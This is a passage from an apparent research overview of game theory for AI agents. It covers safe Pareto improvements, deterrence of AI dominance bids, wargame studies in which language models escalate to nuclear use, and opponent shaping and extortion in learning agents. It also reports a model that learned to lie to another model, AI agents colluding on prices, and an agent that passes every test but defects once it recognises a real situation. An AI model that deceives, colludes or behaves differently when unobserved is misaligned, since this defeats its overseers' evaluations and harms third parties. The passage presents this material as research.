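| dare | swerve | B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 3 |
| swerve | dare | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 3, 5 |
| swerve | swerve | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 4, 4 |
| dare | dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This kind of rescaling doesn't affect which risks are worth taking, so a player who would have dared in the original game should write "dare" in the new one. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces, so they can sign the agreement without settling who would have won. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because, if writing "dare" became harmless, both players would write it more often and the new game would no longer match the old one.

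The method assumes that the players can make binding joint commitments, ignore any option that is always worse than another, and play games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, is plausible for agents that consider only payoffs, but less so for people, who may feel differently about writing a word than about driving at someone.

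In the earlier version of Chicken, with payoffs of 0, ±10 and −100, payments between the drivers can't produce a safe improvement, because the payoffs sum to zero unless the drivers crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The drivers commit to always swerving, so they never crash, but they still write "dare" or "swerve" and pay each other whatever reproduces the original payoffs. If both write "dare", each pays the outsider 100. An outsider who expects this to happen 1% of the time should pay up to 2 units in advance for the right to the money. If the drivers receive the full 2 units and split them equally, each averages 0 instead of −1.

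The outsider must have no influence over what the drivers write, and the drivers must not commit to a strategy before the sale or change their expectations because of the price. The payments must also be as bad for the drivers as the crash would have been. That may be possible when the threatened loss is money or electricity, but an agent facing its own destruction may have nothing of equal value to pay with.

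Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Adding payments to the written-move method made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. If they can't agree, they play the original game. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they allow one player to gain at the other's expense.

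*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another version of the idea, in which programs can renegotiate. If their original demands would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs switch to one that both prefer, so demands for 75 and 35 units need not end in war. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a third party who decides which game two people will play.

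### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of nuclear deterrence to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The sabotage could be covert, or it could involve open cyberattacks or physical strikes. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from such a bid.

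Nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack that provoked it, whereas sabotage could stop a project before it succeeds. A state might therefore want to sabotage its rival's project even without a prior commitment, in which case saying that it will do so would be a warning and not a threat. Suppose state B would lose 100 units if state A's project succeeded, and would lose 30 to A's reprisals if it sabotaged the project. If sabotage stops the project with probability 0.6, it is worth 60 − 30 = 30 to B. If the probability is only 0.2, it is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and B has to bluff or find a way to commit itself to sabotage in advance.

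Critics doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough, or that states would know when to use it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts the proposal's picture of the strategic situation, but argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that attacks would be hard to attribute and that states might be unable to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find each other's progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

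These problems make each other worse. A state that can't see how far its rival has got may attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one has succeeded. The rival has a reason to hide its own work and protect it from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

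Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage in any case, and argue that the right stabilising measures could turn these threats into deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether states would be willing to act, since a declining power often has a motive for preventive attack, but it is weaker on doubts about what states can observe. If states are determined to act but can't see what their rivals are doing, sabotage becomes more likely without becoming a better deterrent.

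### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have used language models to simulate crises that would be too dangerous to stage. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that all five of the tested models escalated conflicts to some extent. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

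*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

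At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Credible threats did not guarantee restraint either. When two copies of Claude played each other, each had good reason to believe the other's threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

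All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's simulation. A model chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into it. An accident could replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent was not told that the change was unintended. The commentary *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. The rule resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that the experimenter set the odds.

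The scoring also gave a model trying to win a strong reason to escalate and little reason to concede. On each turn, territory went to the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that the effect of deadlines can't be fully separated from the scenarios that contained them.

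League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* by leaving the goals open. In their game, models playing two nuclear states with a border dispute avoided war, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that objectives matter more than the models' dispositions, but they ran each version only a few times. Their models could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list.

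Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from public writing about nuclear strategy, which contains much about threats and resolve and little about accepting defeat. States also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining.

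The largest test used single questions instead of extended games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country the model advised and asking each version five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models chose one of these nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so a single run is weak evidence about a model.

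Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed deterrence altogether. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, in a board game where launching them guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2 was one of them, and its results in the three studies differ enormously:

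| Study and setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, expert-written crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent, English prompts, no retaliation possible | Every run |

The studies count different things, but a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons can't explain differences this large. The results depend heavily on the model's goal and what it loses under the rules. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame involving language models should inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable case for its safety. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to expose failures in the models themselves.

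## Cooperation through repeated dealings and mutual learning

Two agents that expect to deal with each other many times can deter cheating without missiles or sabotage, because each can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate from then on.

### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If A keeps cooperating, it gets 3 in every round. If A defects, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

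3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

A gains 2 by cheating and then loses 2 in each later round, so A benefits from cheating only if it expects fewer than one more round on average. When δ is 0.9, A gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by cheating.

Impatience has the same effect as a risk that the game will end. If the chance of another round is 0.8, but A values a unit in the next round at 0.6 of a unit today, the effective δ is 0.48 and A defects.

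The threshold also depends on how defection is punished. Tit for Tat resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, so A could defect and cooperate in alternate rounds, earning 5 and then 0. This earns more than steady cooperation if δ is below 2/3.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists in the 1950s knew that repetition makes many new equilibria possible, but nobody had published a proof, so they called the result the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version. In an endlessly repeated game between two sufficiently patient players, an equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. The players would have reason to carry out the threats that sustain this equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem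 also requires, roughly, that the players' payoffs can vary independently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain an average of 3 each, or get stuck at 1.1 each. They can also sustain an unequal arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every other round, so A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If B ever defects, A defects forever after and B gets only 1 per round, so a patient B keeps cooperating.

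Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely, because permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are and however well they have learned to predict each other.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies against each other in two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for Tat won both. It can never outscore its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has. It had the highest total score because it cooperated profitably with many opponents. Axelrod concluded that players should reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and should not defect first, try to outscore the other player, or be too clever.

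The code for all 63 entries in the second tournament survives, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes the first systematic attempt to reproduce its results. Other researchers doubt that Tit for Tat's victories show that it is a good general strategy. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the criterion for winning.

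Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, and earlier champions no longer ranked near the top. The best strategies still tended to be "nice" and to reciprocate, but contrary to two of Axelrod's lessons, being clever and being slightly envious also helped. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the other entrants did on average, so the best way to play depends on the other entrants.

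### Last rounds, mistakes and removable partners

Cooperation can unravel if both players know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known.

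This reasoning is fragile because it assumes that each player is certain the other is rational and has the usual payoffs. Suppose that A and B will play 100 rounds. A thinks B probably always defects, but might be a simple program that plays Tit for Tat. A could cooperate until either B defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. This earns 302 against Tit for Tat and 99 against constant defection, while defecting in every round earns 104 and 100. A therefore expects to earn more by starting with cooperation if it thinks the chance that B plays Tit for Tat is above 1/199, or about 0.5%. A rational B that foresees this has a reason to imitate Tit for Tat until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a little uncertainty of this kind can support nearly the same range of outcomes in a long finite game as in an endless one.

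Mistakes are a more practical problem. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. In the long run, even if mistakes are very rare, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, so they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Two grim trigger players do even worse, because one mistake ends their cooperation permanently.

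Under a more generous strategy, B forgives each defection with probability *g*. A patient A gains 2 by defecting once, but if it then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round unless B forgives it. The expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so B can forgive up to a third of defections without making cheating profitable. Glynatsi and colleagues found that generosity helped in tournaments with random mistakes.

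The threat of future punishment is weakest when A can eliminate B. Suppose that A gets 5 in the round in which it removes B and *x* in every round after that. A cooperates only if

δ ≥ 2 / (5 − *x*)

If *x* is 1, the threshold is one half, as before. If A can use B's resources to earn 2 per round, the threshold rises to two thirds. If *x* is 3 or more, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Repetition therefore protects B only while A does better with B than without B. However, A might also hold back if other agents would refuse to deal with A afterwards.

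If agents A and B both know that A will be strong enough to remove B in round 50, that round acts as a known last round, and cooperation can break down well before it.

### Why independent learners defect

So far, the players have chosen their strategies by reasoning about the game. Many AI systems instead learn by reinforcement. They try actions and become more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. A naive learner improves its own policy as if the other player's policy were fixed.

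Suppose A and B both start by cooperating at random half the time. Against such an opponent, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so each learns to defect more. As B defects more often, A's rewards fall, but defecting is still A's best response to B's current behaviour. A's learning rule does not account for the fact that A's own defections are teaching B to defect.

Researchers have seen mutual defection since at least 1996, when Sandholm and Crites found that two simple reinforcement learners ended in it, but it is not inevitable. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 result by Bertrand and colleagues in which learners that started with optimistic expectations and played against themselves found Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats its last move if that move did well and switches if it did not.

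### Learning to influence a learner

Opponent shaping is the practice of choosing one's behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. The first method of this kind for reinforcement learners was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. At each update, a LOLA agent A:

1. estimates B's current policy and how B's score would change if B adjusted it;
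2. predicts B's next learning step, on the assumption that B is a naive learner;
3. works out how that step would differ if A's own policy were slightly different;
4. changes its policy to improve its score after B's predicted step.

If a single number θ describes each policy, and *V* is a player's expected total reward, A changes θ<sub>A</sub> in proportion to

∂*V*<sub>A</sub>/∂θ<sub>A</sub> + η × (∂*V*<sub>A</sub>/∂θ<sub>B</sub>) × (∂²*V*<sub>B</sub>/∂θ<sub>A</sub>∂θ<sub>B</sub>)

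A naive learner uses only the first term. The second term multiplies the size of B's learning steps (η), the benefit to A of a change in B's policy, and the effect of A's policy on the direction in which B learns. Suppose that punishing defection slightly more often would reduce A's current score by 1 but make B's next step more cooperative, which is worth 3 to A. A naive learner would reject the change because of the loss of 1, while a LOLA agent would adopt it for the net gain of 2.

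Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection pays −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played Tit for Tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. In a separate test, the researchers paired the learning rules with each other:

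| | B is naive | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A is naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A does better with LOLA whichever rule B uses, so self-interested agents have a reason to adopt it. Agents that assumed their opponent was using LOLA and tried to exploit this did no better against it.

LOLA needs information that a rival would normally hide, such as the internal parameters of B's policy. In a game about collecting coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour rather than the other player's when they knew these parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. *COLA* (2022) also faults LOLA agents for treating their opponents as naive even when they face other LOLA agents, so each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it.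 *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a later method, M-FOS, that does not use an explicit model of the opponent.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues reduced opponent shaping to a much simpler rule, which doesn't require simulating the other agent's learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces A's own advantage with

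A's advantage now + *w* × (sum of A's past advantages) × (B's advantage now)

where *w* is a positive weight and recent advantages count for more. Suppose that helping B has an advantage of −1 for A and +3 for B, and that *w* is 0.5. If A's past advantages add up to +2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so A becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, the total is −4, and A becomes less likely to help. The rule therefore rewards B when the relationship has gone well for A and punishes B when it has not. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained in this way learned something close to Tit for Tat.

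Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in a game in which seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Two agents were greedy, and the other five were copies of the agent under test. On a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is that of an agent trained to exploit others, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. The Advantage Alignment score comes from the best of ten training runs, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance.

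Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the rule to language models. In one of their games, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, one player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, depending on who has the winning hand at rock, paper, scissors. Each player sees only its own hand, but they can exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. They do best if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 per round.

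Models from several families became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. They described their hands honestly but demanded all the coins, and averaged 27.5. Models trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 with each other and lost little to greedy opponents. A new model trained specifically to beat a fixed opponent learned to lie about which hand had won when that opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model running with little reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the lies. The new model learned to cooperate when its opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment.

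Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play. The training also uses the other agent's advantages, although the finished model doesn't need them. A single developer can supply this information by training copies of a model against each other, but rival developers may be unwilling to share it.

### Extortion

An agent that can teach others to cooperate can also teach them to accept a bad deal. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that fix a relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. In one example, A makes sure that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times B's gain. A only needs to remember the previous round:

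| Previous round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If B always cooperates, A averages 3.73 and B averages 1.91. If B always defects, B ends up averaging 1. A naive learner therefore learns to cooperate with A, even though A defects in more than a third of the rounds.

Extortion can work on people too. In laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate program outscored a generous one when the game was long and the human players knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

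Extortion works less well against strategies that don't give in. Glynatsi and colleagues found that extortionate strategies usually do badly in tournaments. Two extortioners that follow the table above eventually defect against each other forever. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, extortionate strategies also fail to take over populations in which successful strategies spread. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that players who refuse to give in can foster fairness and cooperation.

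### When mutual shaping leads to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how extortion can turn into cooperation. Its learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against the same partner, which updates its policy between games. The agent remembers the whole series, so it can observe the partner learning. The training rule gives each action credit for rewards in later games, including rewards that result from the action's effect on the partner's updates. Unlike LOLA, this method doesn't need access to the partner's parameters.

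Against naive learners, these agents learned to extort, even if they started out always defecting. When two trained extortioners then learned from playing each other, both became cooperative. An extortioner rewards its partner for cooperating more, so each pushed the other to cooperate. In the example from Press and Dyson, either of two deadlocked extortioners could raise its own score from 1 to 1.91 by always cooperating.

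Cooperation emerged in groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents, but groups of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that learning-aware agents can't watch each other learn from one game to the next, so they don't discover that their behaviour can change a partner's. In mixed groups, they learn from naive agents that they can influence a partner, and from other learning-aware agents that extortion has limits.

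The same explanation accounts for LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead models an opponent that is still close to the real one, which is also a shaper. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look many steps ahead, the modelled opponent became easy to exploit. The agents then tried to extort each other, and both did badly.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without a special shaping rule. Their agents were sequence models, which can adapt to an opponent within a single game from the record of play so far. The agents played half their 100-round games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other, even under a standard reinforcement-learning method.

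Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. An agent trained only on fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and find the best response during the game. A second agent then learned to extort the first by exploiting this tendency to adapt. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

Changing the main experiment so that the agents trained only against each other led to mutual defection, as did telling them at the start who their opponent was. The second result also fits the theory of finite games, in which uncertainty about the other player can sustain cooperation. The experiment covered only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, using small networks and a fixed last round. A more capable learner might notice the last round and exploit it.

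In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find a learning rule instead of designing one by hand. The resulting rule, DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and observations. By the end of 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner was cooperating with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore obtained cooperation by changing its behaviour as its opponent learned.

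Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and separately trained versions cooperated about as often. But 40% of the training games were between copies, and in those games both agents received credit for their average score. This directly rewarded each copy for helping the other, so the result is weak evidence that purely selfish shapers would learn to cooperate.

Lee and colleagues also report a failure in Chicken. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners and kept driving straight. DUOS, which had trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, did not yield to them, so most of these games ended in crashes. Shapers trained only against naive learners can therefore be dangerous to each other. Mutual shaping has led to cooperation mainly when training also included opponents that could resist, and in games where neither player could permanently remove the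 other.

### Cooperation at others' expense

The payoffs in these games include only what the players gain or lose, so an outcome that is good for both may be bad for everyone else. Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations share a daily profit of 400 by keeping their prices high. Either could undercut the other slightly and take almost all of the 400, but the other would then cut its price too, and both profits would fall to zero. Each station compares 200 a day with 400 once, so the high price is stable if δ is at least one half, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Drivers pay for this cooperation, which is why competition law forbids cartels. Researchers have observed AI agents colluding on prices too. In the same way, A and B could sustain an agreement to keep a third agent off the electricity grid, with each threatening to stop cooperating if the other let it in.

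## Cooperation between agents that can read or resemble each other

If agents A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, neither can punish defection in a later round, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. But this argument depends on the assumption that B's move stays the same when A changes its strategy. That assumption is false if B reads A's code before moving, and some philosophers think that A should reason differently if B is its exact copy.

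### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose A and B each submit a program to play for them, and each program sees the other's source code before it moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that program equilibrium allows credible commitments that an ordinary game does not, because each program can inspect the other.

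The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because the best response to a program that always defects is to defect.

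CliqueBot is brittle. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two players who wrote their programs separately would almost never cooperate.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without having identical code but would never cooperate with a defector. One such program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must follow from a fixed set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can describe programs encoded as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements,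 no defector can exploit FairBot.

When FairBot meets its own copy, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the axioms prove this conditional because it describes FairBot's code, which cooperates if a proof of cooperation exists.

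The theorem is surprising, because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds like something that good axioms should prove about every statement. In fact, they prove it only for statements that they can prove anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The steps are:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P is true" is provable, because that is what L states.
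2. "L is provable" is then provable too, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that the axioms can describe.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By FairBot's code, if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. This last statement is L itself, so the argument has now proved L.
6. Since L is provable, step 4 implies that P is true.

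The axioms are strong enough for all these steps, so they prove P. Each copy of FairBot finds the proof in its search and cooperates. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can get more than 3 against it, and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, defects against that program and gets 5. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

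PrudentBot's second check needs an extra axiom, which states that the other axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof fails. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so a proof that the search fails would also prove that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

### Searches with a limit

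FairBot has unlimited time to search, but a real program has to stop at some point, perhaps after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Copies of this limited FairBot still cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for limited searches, which avoids the apparent need for A to prove that B will prove that A will prove something, and so on.

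Critch and two colleagues later named this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When two copies of CupodBot meet, Löb's argument lets each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for a specific set of axioms in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

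The solution relies on symmetry. The axioms treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

| | B submits DupocBot | B submits CupodBot |
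|---|---|---|
| **A submits DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **A submits CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by submitting DupocBot, whichever of the two programs B submits. DupocBot requires evidence before it cooperates, while the other program cooperates by default. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results by computer, using about 159,000 lines of formal proof, mostly written by AI agents.

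A program with a limited proof search can also fail to recognise an opponent that would cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. This program would cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot could establish that within its limit only by finding a short proof that the other program's search fails. Proving that a search fails can take more work than the search itself. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

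### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent to find out what it will do, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a version of FairBot that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move.

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping the chain, so the chain contains 20 program runs on average and is certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies this move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate.

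A constant defector can exploit this program slightly. It gets 5 in one game out of 20 and 1 in the rest, averaging 1.2, but it would get 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, no opponent gains by defecting, even occasionally, as long as ε is at most one third. The same limit applied to forgiving defections in the repeated game, because simulating the other program plays the same role as remembering its last move.

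*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating and proving versions of FairBot also cooperate with each other, so players can cooperate without choosing the same method. The simulator is certain to cooperate if the prover does, so the prover faces the same circularity as it does against its own copy, and Löb's theorem resolves it in the same way.

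### How much the agents must see

Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs would spread in a population where successful ones become more common. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and several simulators. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DupocBot at least one time in nine.

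The researchers then gave each program only probabilities for which of the eight programs it faced. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, signals that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity led to universal defection, while signals that removed 48% led every population to full cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly. The sharp threshold depends on how the researchers settled the cases that logic leaves open, and they don't know whether it would hold for large neural networks.

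The agents must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. If A can show B a copy of FairBot and then run a defector, B learns nothing by reading it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but plays any move the first player chooses. Then, if the players don't randomise, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

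Behavioural tests have the same weakness, because A could behave well on every test and defect whenever it recognises that the situation is real. Secure hardware might certify which program A is running, but B would have to trust the hardware and make sure that nothing else could override the program's output. The sealed boxes that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for conditional disclosure would face the same problem.

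### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Now suppose that A can't read B's code but knows that B is its exact copy, facing the same choice with the same information. They choose separately and will never meet again. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which someone must choose after a reliable predictor has already acted on a prediction of that choice.

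Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. A's choice has no effect on its twin's, so the usual argument for defecting still applies. A friend who could see the twin's move and cared only about A's payoff would urge A to defect in either case. Causal theorists think it is a mistake to cooperate just because doing so is evidence that the twin will too, like avoiding the doctor so as not to learn of an illness. Twins who cooperate get more than twins who defect, but only because they face cooperative opponents, and each would have got even more by defecting.

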